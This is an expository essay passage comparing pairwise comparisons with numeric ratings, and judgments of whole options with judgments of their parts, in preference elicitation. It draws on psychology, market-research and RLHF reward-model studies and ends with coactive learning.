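For a large number of items of nearly equal quality, a standard large-sample calculation gives a more useful threshold. With the same number of answers, comparing wins if

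σ_o < √(4/π) × σ_c ≈ 1.13 × σ_c

A comparison can therefore have slightly more error than a single score and still be the better question to ask. But comparing is better only if people do it more accurately than by scoring both items in their heads and subtracting, which would make the error √2 ≈ 1.41 times that of a single score.

We can also state this threshold as a rate of wrong answers. Suppose we order two items by which one the person scored higher. If this order is wrong 42% of the time, direct comparisons are worth using only if they are wrong less than 40% of the time. If it is wrong 29% of the time, they have to be wrong less than about 24% of the time. The requirement is stricter when items differ widely, because people then pick the better one whether the gap is large or enormous.

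### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), the later journal version, reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 100 workers to either give numbers or compare pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted a tie as half an error.

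| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
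| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was more accurate in all five tasks that had a right answer. The gain exceeded the threshold above for circles and piano notes, roughly met it for spelling, and fell slightly short of it for ages and distances.

The two formats gave about equal results on the last two tasks, which are the closest to preferences. These tasks had no right answer, so the figures show how often workers disagreed with each other. Disagreement is a poor measure of error in matters of taste, since two people can like different taglines without either being wrong.

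Workers who compared finished much sooner, but they saw the items in pairs and so gave half as many answers. The response counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), a reanalysis of these data, work out to ten pairs per worker for the 20 search results. Each comparison therefore took 10.5 seconds, and each score took 9.3. For the taglines, a comparison took about 50 seconds and a score about 34. In both tasks, comparing two items took longer than scoring one item but less time than scoring two.

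In three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five workers at a time, and comparing then did better than one would expect from the error rates. The average squared error for distances was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores, and for spelling the two errors were almost equal. Comparisons also gave a more accurate ranking in all three tasks, although the rankings were based on half as many answers.

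One likely reason is that people use numbers differently. Someone who overestimates every distance by half still puts the cities in the right order, so the conversion counts no errors, but averaging that person's numbers with other people's distorts the result. (The distance figures are also less certain than the rest. The 2014 version gives an error rate of 46% for scored distances instead of 20%, and the ranking from the combined scores was close to random, which fits the higher figure better.)

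A program that serves one traveller doesn't have to combine several people's scales, so comparing loses part of this advantage over scoring, though the traveller's own scale can still drift.

### When the form of the question changes the answer

Collecting more answers reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove systematic differences between how people compare and how they score. Psychologists have known about these differences since the 1970s. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic case, the *preference reversal*, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher number.

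Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated preference reversals in 1971 with pairs of bets. One bet might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. Careless answers would produce reversals in both directions, but people were much less likely to choose the long shot and price the safer bet higher. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

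Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic found a related pattern in 1988, the *prominence effect*. People give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose than when they state a number. In one problem, one road-safety programme would cost $55 million and leave 500 casualties a year, and another would cost $12 million and leave 570. About two-thirds of people chose the safer programme. Other people saw the same problem with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the safer programme at the original costs.

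In 1996, Christopher Hsee showed that people's preferences can depend on whether they see the options together, as well as on the form of their answer. One second-hand dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and another had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay $27 on average for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one. People who saw only one would pay $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller. Everyone gave a price, so the reversal can't come from switching between numbers and choices. A torn cover is easy to judge on its own, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000.

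A traveller who compares two trips instead of scoring one therefore both sees an alternative and no longer gives a number. If their answers improve, a program could get some of the benefit by showing two trips side by side and still asking for a score for each.

### Which answer should count

These effects mean that a program can learn different weights from choices and from numbers even if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose the traveller's choices imply that saving an hour is worth €40 to them, but the numbers they state imply €20. If a faster train saves two hours and costs €60 more, it comes out €20 better than the slower train under the weights from choices and €20 worse under the stated weights. Asking more questions would make each set of weights more precise but would not remove the difference between them.

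If the program is meant to predict what the traveller would book, it should rely on the traveller's choices, because booking is a choice. The case for using numbers is stronger when a program applies the same trade-off to thousands of combinations. Choosing the safer road programme is easy to justify, and a person can do it without noticing that the extra safety costs about $600,000 for each casualty avoided. Filling in the missing cost makes them consider that rate, although it may also make them think too much about money.

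Seeing two options together helps people judge an attribute that matters but is hard to evaluate alone, such as the number of entries in a dictionary. It can also mislead them when a difference is noticeable only side by side. A hotel room may look small only beside a photograph of a larger one, and the difference may not matter once the traveller arrives, because they will take only one of the trips. That favours judging trips separately.

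Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for answers that stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and that predict what people actually do. In their view, some answers don't reflect any preference, while others reflect preferences that people construct on the spot, which carry some information but may not hold in another context. They tested two datasets of people's judgements about AI systems. Leaving out the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

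The program could ask the traveller about a few important trade-offs in both formats. If both sets of weights lead to the same trip, the difference between them doesn't matter. Otherwise, the program could show both trips and explain which trade-off separates them. The final decision would then rest on a choice between the two trips, but the traveller would at least know what they were trading.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same AI outputs

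Developers of language models face the same question on a much larger scale. They ask people either to rate single answers from a model or to compare two answers to the same prompt. They then train a *reward model* to predict these judgements and use its predictions to guide further training of the language model.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected two kinds of judgment from people on 500 pairs of answers: a rating from 1 to 7 for each answer, and a choice of the better answer in each pair, with ties allowed. The two formats matched on 40.6% of the pairs. In another 45%, one format gave a tie and the other didn't. They gave opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs, which is about a third of the pairs in which both had a winner. Mismatches were more common when the answers were close in quality.

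Part of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparisons matched the majority view of three others only 62.7% of the time, even when a tie called by one side counted as half a match.

Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on ratings and comparisons from GPT-3.5, not from people. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, and people judged those picks against an older model's answers. When people compared answers, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings. Which reward model did better therefore depended on whether people compared or rated the answers, and a study that both trains and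 tests with comparisons may overstate the advantage of comparisons.

A year later, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared the best reward model of each kind on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model gives the better answer a higher score. The two models scored 92.7 and 93.0. A model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons, including how strong each preference was, scored 93.7.

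*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the effect of seeing two items from the effect of choosing between them. The same professional translators judged the same machine translations in three formats. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or only said which of the two was better. In the first two formats, a formula turned the number and severity of errors into a score. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

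| Format | Agreement, Chinese to English | Agreement, English to German | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation, mark errors | 0.22 | 0.23 | 7% in both |
| Two translations, mark errors | 0.25 | 0.36 | 17% and 12% |
| Two translations, pick the better one | 0.24 | 0.24 | 19% and 16% |

Agreement was highest when translators saw both translations and still marked the errors. When they only picked the better one, some or nearly all of the gain over marking translations separately disappeared, perhaps because they had to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. When the same error appeared in both Chinese-to-English translations, translators marked the same words in both only 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 68% of the time if they saw them together. These results suggest that seeing a second translation helped more than choosing between the two did.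 The evidence is imperfect because the single-translation judgements date from 2023 and the others from 2024, and the translators never had to come up with an overall score. Picking the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested actual scores, but with only eight people. Participants rated how well captions fitted images from 1 to 5 and also compared captions. When their ratings were converted to comparisons, two people agreed 85% of the time on average. When they compared captions directly, they agreed 95% of the time across different images and 90% for two captions of the same image.

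The 95% is misleading because those pairs were easy, with an average quality gap of 2.57 points. The same-image pairs are a fairer test because their average gap was 1.16 points, slightly below the 1.39 between the captions that people rated one by one. Comparing still did better than rating, 90% to 85%, but the study is too small for a difference of five percentage points to mean much.

Minni and colleagues found that a rating took 10.2 seconds and a comparison about 9.5. They also cite a study of art in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison 10. They suggest that comparing saves more time when the judgement is difficult, because in an easy task people spend much of the time reading the two captions.

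All these studies measure agreement between people, but the traveller's program needs one person to give the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers and repeated the task three days later. They chose the same answer both times in 68% of 75 pairs. This shows that comparisons aren't especially stable, but there was no similar test of ratings, so we can't tell which format is more stable.

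### What a number adds

The people in that study could say whether an answer was slightly better or much better. They repeated 34 of their 46 strong preferences (74%) and 17 of their 29 slight ones (59%). The difference could be due to chance in a sample this small, but one would expect people to repeat strong preferences more often. A program that records how strong each preference is can give less weight to the weak ones.

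Strength of preference also matters when a program has to trade one improvement for another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) describe two versions of a language model. One corrects a dangerous medical error, and the other improves the style of two harmless answers. Counting wins favours the second version by two to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can reliably find the preferred model from comparisons of single answers alone. Two people who agree about which answer is better for every prompt would make identical comparisons, but they can still want different models because they disagree about which prompts matter most.

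The percentage of people who choose the better answer doesn't show how much better it is. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake. The same is true of an answer without dangerous medical advice, so both improvements look equally important.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. This keeps the comparison and adds a number. They collected amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, and people reported informally that giving an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing. In a smaller test, people judged two models that differed on only three prompts and said which model they preferred overall. A method that used the amounts picked the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for one that used only the choices. In the 48 cases out of 401 where the methods disagreed, the method using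 amounts was right 92% of the time and the one using choices 33%.

The prices predicted the overall choice, which was the standard here, better than the separate choices did, even though nobody actually paid. The bets from 1971 are a reason to be careful with prices, but any bias from pricing did less harm here than leaving out the strength of preference.

Scores have practical advantages too. A low score for each of two trips shows that the traveller dislikes both, while a comparison shows only which one they prefer. A score also lets a program rank a new item against the others without asking for more comparisons. Even noisy scores can be useful. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated a simulated robot arm's attempts at a task, and often gave different ratings to attempts that were about equally successful by the task's own measure. A reward model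 trained on their ratings still worked nearly as well as one trained on simulated ratings without those inconsistencies.

The formats are also useful at different stages. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) considers how to find the best few items on a small budget, using both thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and comparisons. Ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, and they quickly remove weak candidates. Comparisons are better for ordering the rest, but they waste effort if the program pairs a strong candidate with a hopeless one. The traveller would therefore rate a range of trips first and then compare the best two or three.

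## Do people judge wholes more reliably than parts?

Market researchers have compared the two kinds of question for decades, because companies want to know which products will sell before they build them. *Conjoint analysis* shows people complete product descriptions, asks them to rate, rank or choose between them, and works out the value of each feature from the answers. The *self-explicated* approach asks people to score the settings of each attribute and to say how important each attribute is. A program then adds up the results:

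utility = importance₁ × score₁ + importance₂ × score₂ + … + importanceₙ × scoreₙ

This is close to the local method of Gelain and colleagues, except that their method has no separate question about importance.

In the 1990s, companies probably used conjoint analysis more than a thousand times a year. Sattler and Hensel-Börner (2007), in *A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches*, attribute part of its popularity to a belief that it predicts what people want better than simpler methods do. They point out that studies have often failed to find this advantage, and that scoring the parts is clearly quicker and cheaper.

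In a 1997 experiment, people scored the parts, then judged whole products described only by the attributes that mattered most to them. Combining both sets of answers predicted choices slightly worse than the part scores alone, though the difference could have been due to chance. But in a German comparison, choices between whole products predicted clearly better than part scores did. Neither result isolates the effect of judging wholes, because the answer format also changed.

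### Coffee machines, in parts and whole

*An Empirical Comparison of CBC and AHP for Measuring Consumer Preferences* (Meißner and Decker, 2009) came closer to a fair test because both groups made comparisons. The researchers randomly assigned coffee drinkers to one of two questionnaires about single-cup coffee machines with six attributes, including price, brand, design and material.

In the first, 58 people answered 13 questions, each showing three complete machines, and chose the best one or none of them. In the second, 61 people compared parts, using a version of the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP). In 25 questions they compared two settings of the same attribute, such as two designs, and in another 12 they chose which of two attributes mattered more. They also rated the strength of each preference on a nine-point scale.

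Everyone also chose between three complete machines in two separate tasks, and Meißner and Decker checked how well each method predicted those choices.

| | Compared parts | Chose between whole machines |
|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly | 68.0% | 69.8% |
| Average error in the predicted share choosing each machine | 1.6 percentage points | 6.3 percentage points |
| Ease (1 = very difficult, 9 = very simple) | 6.7 | 6.1 |
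| Realism (1 to 9) | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 9) | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Average time | 8.0 minutes | 7.3 minutes |

The first row is essentially a tie. It comes from 83 correct predictions out of 122 and 81 out of 116, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points in either direction. Both methods also did fairly well considering how inconsistent the choices were. One of the tasks appeared twice, and only about 77% of people in each group chose the same machine both times. If someone picks their favourite with probability π each time, and there is only one serious rival, the two choices match with probability

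π² + (1 − π)²

A match rate of 77% gives a π of about 87%, which is the most that even perfect knowledge of people's preferences could predict.

This repeated task is also the study's only direct measure of reliability. It shows that people often change their minds about whole products within a few minutes. The study didn't repeat any questions about parts, so we can't tell whether those answers were steadier.

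The difference in predicted shares is larger, and statistically significant. AHP predicted 39 individual choices wrongly, but the errors mostly cancelled out, so the predicted number of people choosing each machine was off by only about one on average. This would matter more to a manufacturer than to a traveller, because errors can't cancel out when a program recommends one trip to one person.

The ratings of ease are harder to reconcile with the claim about complete solutions. People found questions about parts somewhat easier, more realistic and more enjoyable. People given these questions answered almost three times as many in about the same time, and each answer could contain more information. By the calculation in the section on what comparisons leave undetermined, 37 answers on a nine-point scale carry at most 117 bits, while 13 choices among four options carry at most 26. The ratings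 aren't decisive, since each person tried only one questionnaire and choosing between three machines is harder than choosing between two. But they are evidence from people that questions about parts are easier, and the CLEO papers include no such evidence about ease for either kind of question.

### Predicting choices between wholes

The prediction test also favoured the whole-product questionnaire because both used the same format, with three machines described by six attributes. The people who had answered that questionnaire had already learned the format in 13 questions.

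That can help for reasons that have little to do with measuring preferences well. Suppose a person finds the descriptions tiring and looks mainly at the price. Conjoint analysis then assigns a large weight to price, which predicts the person's next tired choice. Part questions might reveal that the person also cares about the design, but taking this into account would count as a mistake in the test. Similarly, the better training format for the AI reward models of Bansal and colleagues depended on the format of the test.

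Habits formed during the questionnaire make the problem worse. Researchers who tracked people's eye and mouse movements found that, as the questionnaire went on, people relied more on ways of deciding that suited it. Their answers became less useful for predicting other behaviour, and predictions were best after as few as seven questions. CLEO typically needed 22 to 69 comparisons in its simulations, and its simulated users never developed such habits.

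A reasonable reply is that buying a coffee machine is itself a choice between whole products, and if people in a shop look mainly at the price, a company should know that. The reply works less well for a program meant to find the best trip for a traveller, who may regret having ignored everything except the price. The tie in the coffee study is a good result for part questions, since the test gave them no advantage.

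### Importance without a range

Part questions have a serious problem of their own when they ask how important an attribute is, because the answer depends on how much the attribute varies. Price matters a great deal if hotels cost between €80 and €180, and very little if they all cost between €80 and €90. If a program scores the cheapest hotel 10 and the most expensive 0 in both cases, the weight on price should be a tenth as large in the second case, before the program rescales the weights to add up to 1.

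People don't adjust their answers nearly enough. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three ways of asking in two experiments. Researchers measure the adjustment with an index that is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust as much as the theory requires. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the values from Fischer's experiments:

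| Question | Range sensitivity |
|---|---|
| "How important is price?" | 0.12 |
| "How important is the change from the highest price to the lowest, compared with such changes in other attributes?" (*swing weights*) | 0.62 |
| "How much more would you pay for a given improvement in another attribute?" (*trade-offs*) | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Fischer's explanation is that people take more account of the range when a question makes them compare the values of different attributes. In *Measurement of preferences with self-explicated approaches*, Schlereth, Eckert and colleagues (2014) similarly sort part-scoring methods by whether they require people to make trade-offs.

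Monat's example of buying a car shows how much damage this can do. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The cheapest, the Cavalier, is the worst or joint worst on everything else. If the program scores each attribute from 0 for the worst of the three cars to 10 for the best, Monat's weights lead to these totals:

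| Adjustment for range | Accord ($16,100) | Saturn ($16,000) | Cavalier ($15,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Partial (0.62) | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Full | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

(Monat prints 0.3 for the Accord in the first row, but the weights give 3.0. The ranking is the same either way.) With no adjustment, a saving of $200 outweighs everything else. Even with the partial adjustment that Fischer found for swing weights, the Cavalier comes out slightly ahead. Monat chose an extreme case, with nearly identical prices and a very large weight on price. He agrees that poor adjustment often leaves the recommendation unchanged.

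These results may mean that people do know how important price is to them, but have a normal range of prices in mind. Monat describes experiments by Beattie and Baron in which people ignored the stated range in five cases out of six. The exception used arbitrary scales that people couldn't relate to anything they knew. On this reading, the error comes from the program applying a general answer to a narrow range. Monat proposes letting the person set the ends of the scale. A buyer who scores a television 0 at $6,000 and 10 at $4,000 would give a $5,200 set 4 and a $5,050 set 4.75. If those two were the most expensive and cheapest sets on offer, and the scale ran only between them, they would get 0 and 10.

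Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that weights based on the range people had in mind were no better than weights collected over other ranges. They also compared asking people directly about importance with inferring the weights by regression. People's answers adjusted too little to the range under both methods, but the bias was smaller with regression.

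To avoid this problem, the AHP questionnaire for coffee machines asked about the settings of each attribute first, so that people knew the range before they judged the attribute's importance. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* tested this order and found that AHP and direct questions about importance were still significantly less sensitive to the range than swing weights and trade-offs were. AHP's good results with coffee machines therefore may not hold for choices with unusually narrow or wide ranges.

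People using the local method don't rate importance, but they could make a similar mistake when scoring parts. A traveller who scores an €80 hotel and a €90 hotel might give them 1 and 0 just to use the whole scale. Comparing two complete trips avoids this particular temptation because the traveller sees the €10 difference alongside what it would buy.

### Splitting an attribute changes its weight

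How a questionnaire divides up a choice can also change the answers. In 1988, Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt asked people to weight three objectives that the researchers had split into three to six attributes. The more finely the researchers divided an objective, the more total weight people gave it.

Suppose the traveller has 100 points to divide between the train, the hotel and the car, and gives 40 to the hotel. If the questionnaire replaces "hotel" with "location", "room" and "breakfast", they may give each of these 20 points. The hotel now has 60 points, although nothing about the trip or the traveller has changed. The questionnaire's designer has unintentionally changed the recommendation, and asking for more precise scores wouldn't help.

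Comparing complete solutions doesn't require the traveller to divide points between items on a list, but it may not remove the effect entirely. A trip description with three lines about the hotel and one about the train could still draw more attention to the hotel.

### Stated weights and inferred weights

In 1971, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies that compared the weights people said they gave to attributes with the weights a program inferred from their judgments. People consistently misjudged their own weights, overstating those of minor attributes and understating how much they relied on a few major ones. Three attributes usually accounted for more than 80% of the predictable variation in a person's judgments.

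The stated weights may be wrong, but the mismatch could also arise because a person who judges dozens of cases skips minor attributes they care about, since keeping track of them is tiring. In that case, the stated weights would be closer to what the person wants, and the inferred weights closer to how they judge when tired. We can't tell from the mismatch alone which explanation is right. Inferred weights also have their own errors, especially when attributes tend to occur together.

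In studies published in 1989 and 1992, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty showed people several sets of weights inferred from different people's judgments and asked them to find their own, which many could do. People may therefore know more about their weights than they can express as numbers.

This supports part of the case for CLEO, since recognizing something does seem easier than specifying it. But these people recognized a set of weights, not a complete solution. A program could therefore learn weights from comparisons of complete solutions and then show them to the traveller ("you seem to care about the hotel twice as much as the train"). If the traveller objected, that would reveal a mistake that more comparisons might not.

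### How much of a whole people can judge

Braziunas and Boutilier, citing Paul Green and V. Srinivasan's work on conjoint analysis, state that people can meaningfully compare outcomes with no more than five or six attributes. This is a sensible working rule for questionnaires but not a sharp limit, because a long description may be easy to judge if two options differ in only one respect. Meißner and Decker followed the same rule and described their coffee machines by six attributes, while CLEO's housing test used 15.

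One of the strongest criticisms of whole questions comes from people who helped to develop them. In *Decomposition Strategies for Constructive Preference Elicitation*, Dragone, Kumar and colleagues (2017) call the need for feedback on complete solutions a major weakness of earlier methods. They argue that a person who has to judge a large solution may become overwhelmed and confused, which makes the answers unreliable. One of these researchers, Andrea Passerini, co-created CLEO and worked on the Choice Perceptron with two of the others, Paolo Dragone and Stefano Teso.

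Part of their evidence is a 2016 experiment in which Pedro Ortega and Alan Stocker gave people small logic puzzles under different time limits. The puzzles had three yes/no variables and eight conditions. When people had too little time, they fell back on their usual answers. Each puzzle had only eight possible settings of its variables, the same number as the trips in our example, while even simple design problems can involve dozens of choices.

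The comparison is suggestive but quite loose. A logic puzzle has a right answer that people must search for, while someone comparing two trips already has both in front of them. The time limits also caused much of the difficulty. People might still make the same kind of mistake in both tasks. An overloaded traveller may fall back on a habit, such as picking the trip with the familiar airline, rather than choose at random, and a program would wrongly treat this as a strong preference.

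### Shortcuts that look like preferences

A common shortcut is to decide by the most important attribute and look at the next only if the options tie. Psychologists call this a *lexicographic* strategy, because dictionaries order words this way. Conjoint analysis normally assumes instead that people weigh all the attributes and add them up.

*Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences* (Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich, 2009) tested which of these two kinds of model better predicts people's judgments. In the study, 142 people, mostly students, ranked 18 skiing jackets described by six attributes and also rated them one at a time from 0 to 100. The researchers left out two jackets, fitted both models to the other 16, and predicted the order of each pair that included at least one left-out jacket. They repeated this for every possible choice of two jackets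 to leave out.

| | Pairs predicted wrongly when people ranked | Pairs predicted wrongly when people rated | People predicted better when ranking | People predicted better when rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up all attributes | 16.1% | 15.2% | 65% | 75% |
| Lexicographic strategy | 18.7% | 20.3% | 35% | 25% |

Adding up was the better model overall, but the lexicographic model did better for about a third of people. Those people do not necessarily take shortcuts every time. Of the 50 people whom the lexicographic model predicted better when they ranked, it also predicted 16 better when they rated, and chance alone would give about 13. Dieckmann and colleagues conclude that many people change strategy with the task. The classification may also be noisy, since a few unusual answers can decide which model fits one person better.

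Larger tasks seem to encourage shortcuts. Dieckmann and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study in which people judged 32 smartphones with seven attributes and the lexicographic model predicted better overall. They think the larger number of options and attributes is a likely reason, although the studies also differed in other ways.

The original trip example shows how a shortcut affects the weights. If the descriptions are long, the traveller might compare the hotels first, then the trains, and consider the car only if the trips match on both. They would like to have a car, so they would then pick the trip that includes one.

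| Comparison | True utilities | Answer with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 010 or 101 | 4 and 5 | 010, because it has the central hotel |
| 110 or 111 | 7 and 4 | 111, because it has a car |
| 011 or 100 | 1 and 3 | 011, because it has the central hotel |

A program can fit all 28 of the traveller's answers with weights of 4 for the hotel, 2 for the train and 1 for the car, because each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones. These weights make the hotel worth more than the train and the car combined, but they don't capture the parking problem. The program recommends 111, and the traveller loses 3 units of utility.

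Nothing in the answers would raise suspicion, because they never contradict each other, the traveller would repeat them the next day, and the learned weights would predict any further comparison. Consistent answers are therefore not enough to show that a person is judging the right thing.

CLEO might be especially prone to this problem because it favours zero weights, so it will usually treat an attribute that the traveller didn't look at as one they don't care about. The random errors in its simulations can't reproduce the problem, because a shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction every time.

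### How many attributes there are

Meißner and Decker group earlier comparisons of AHP and conjoint analysis by how many attributes the product had. Both studies of products with more than six attributes favoured AHP, which asks about parts. Of the five results for products with six or fewer, three favoured conjoint analysis, one favoured AHP and one showed little difference. Two of the three results favouring conjoint analysis came from the same paper.

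The pattern fits the rule of five or six attributes, but the evidence from larger products is partly indirect. One of the two studies compared AHP with adaptive conjoint analysis, which mixes ratings of parts with comparisons of products on only a few attributes. Researchers expect people to struggle with complete products that have many attributes and usually avoid showing them, so few studies have measured how badly people do.

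*Adaptive Self-Explication of Multi-attribute Preferences* (Srinivasan and Netzer, 2007) also compared its method with adaptive conjoint analysis, among others, in a study of digital cameras with 12 attributes. The method was meant to improve the questions about how important each attribute is. When people rate each attribute separately, they can easily say that everything is important. Dividing 100 points among 12 attributes forces them to make trade-offs but is difficult. Srinivasan and Netzer instead asked people to divide points between two attributes at a time. Twelve attributes form 66 pairs, so the program chose a few informative pairs for each person.

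This method predicted people's top choices 35–52% better than three rivals: the older part-scoring method, adaptive conjoint analysis, and another program that chooses its questions adaptively. The percentages are relative, so if a rival predicted 40% of choices correctly, this method would predict 54–61%. In a second study, of laptops with 14 attributes, an adaptive version of the method again did better than all three.

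The older part-scoring method was among the methods that did worse, so the way a program asks about parts can matter more than the choice between parts and wholes did in the coffee study. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Complex Products*, Park, Ding and Rao (2007) used a procedure in which people upgrade a product, and it also predicted choices better than the widely used part-scoring method. Comparing judgments of wholes with simple importance ratings therefore understates how well questions about parts can predict choices.

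These products are not much like the schedules in the original argument for CLEO. A camera with 12 attributes fits in a short table, and each attribute is easy to understand on its own. A schedule with dozens of activities contains far more information, but an experienced planner may see a pattern in it, such as a crowded afternoon. The market-research studies didn't test whether such a planner judges the whole schedule more reliably than its parts, but their results are a reason to be cautious about that claim.

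### Interactions and familiarity

Questions about whole products should have an advantage when attributes interact, but the studies above provide little evidence on this, because conjoint analysis, like part scoring, usually adds up separate values for each attribute. When it does, it can't make full use of any interactions that people notice when they see a whole product.

Seeing the whole also helps only if people consider the parts together. The traveller who took a shortcut saw the central hotel and the car in the same description and still missed the parking problem. A question about just those two parts might have made the problem obvious, but someone would first have had to think of pairing them.

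People judging whole products can also imagine features that aren't in the description. In the coffee study, 77% of the people who compared parts had weights that favoured lower machine prices, but only 48% of those who chose between whole machines did. Meißner and Decker suggest that some people took a high price as a sign of quality. General carelessness doesn't explain the gap, because the questionnaires gave similar results for material and price per cup, which also have an obvious best setting. If the description had included a reliable measure of quality, the same people might have preferred the cheaper machine. A program that learned to recommend expensive machines would be treating a guess about quality as a preference for high prices.

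Familiarity can mean knowing the product, knowing the available options or knowing how to answer the questions. Knowing the product made little measurable difference in the study of skiing jackets. Dieckmann and colleagues expected the 27 active ski instructors in their sample to rely more on a few attributes than the other participants did, but found no significant difference. Both models predicted the instructors' preferences slightly better, but this could be due to chance.

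People who don't know the available options can give misleading answers about parts. *Agile Preference Models based on Soft Constraints* (Faltings, Pu and Zhang, 2005) gives the example of a traveller who wants to arrive by 15:00. A program prompts the traveller for a preferred departure time. The traveller assumes that the journey takes five hours with a change of planes, so they answer 10:00. But a new direct flight leaves at 12:30 and arrives at 14:30, and a search based on the traveller's answer won't find it. If the program had shown them the direct flight, they could have recognized it as better immediately. Asking for the preferred arrival time would also have avoided the mistake, but the program's designer would have had to know that arrival time was what mattered.

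Knowing how to answer matters more for part questions, which often use unfamiliar scales. Meißner and Decker noticed that people often didn't understand the standard AHP scale, so they replaced it with a simpler one. In the earlier studies of simple products that they list, people untrained in preference measurement did better with conjoint analysis, in one case by a wide margin. In the coffee study, where people were also untrained but had the simpler scale, conjoint analysis had almost no advantage.

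## Asking about parts without asking for scores

A traveller who can't say what a hire car is worth, and would rather not compare two long itineraries, can still cross out the car in a proposed trip. If the program proposed 111, where the last 1 means the car is included, this shows that the traveller prefers 110. The correction compares two complete solutions, so it needs no scale, but the traveller only has to think about one part.

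In each round of *coactive learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012, *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*), the program proposes the best solution under its current weights, and the person returns a better one. The program then corrects its weights as the Choice Perceptron does, except that the person supplies the second solution.

Suppose the program starts with weights of zero for the original trip and breaks ties at random:

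| Program proposes | Traveller returns | New weights (train, centre, car, centre with car) |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 110 | 0, 0, −1, −1 |
| 000 | 010 | 0, 1, −1, −1 |
| 010 | 110 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

The next proposal is 110, which the traveller can't improve. The weight given to the car is wrong, because the traveller's only complaint about a car was about a trip with a central hotel. This error only matters if the central hotels sell out.

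### How good the improvements have to be

The person doesn't have to find the best solution. Shivaswamy and Joachims assume only that each improvement closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the proposal and the best solution:

u(improved) − u(proposed) ≥ α × (u(best) − u(proposed))

When the traveller added the central hotel to 000, they closed 4 of the 7 units, or 57% of the gap. If this assumption holds in every round, the average utility loss over T rounds is at most

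2 × R × ‖w‖ / (α × √T)

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of true weights, and R is an upper limit on the length of any solution's feature vector. An extra term covers improvements that fall short.

The proof compares two rates of growth. The program always proposes the solution that its current weights score highest, so a correction never reinforces those weights, and their length grows no faster than √T. Each improvement also moves the weights towards the true ones by exactly the utility gained. The total gain therefore can't grow faster than √T either, so the average gain, and with it the average loss, must shrink. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate in general.

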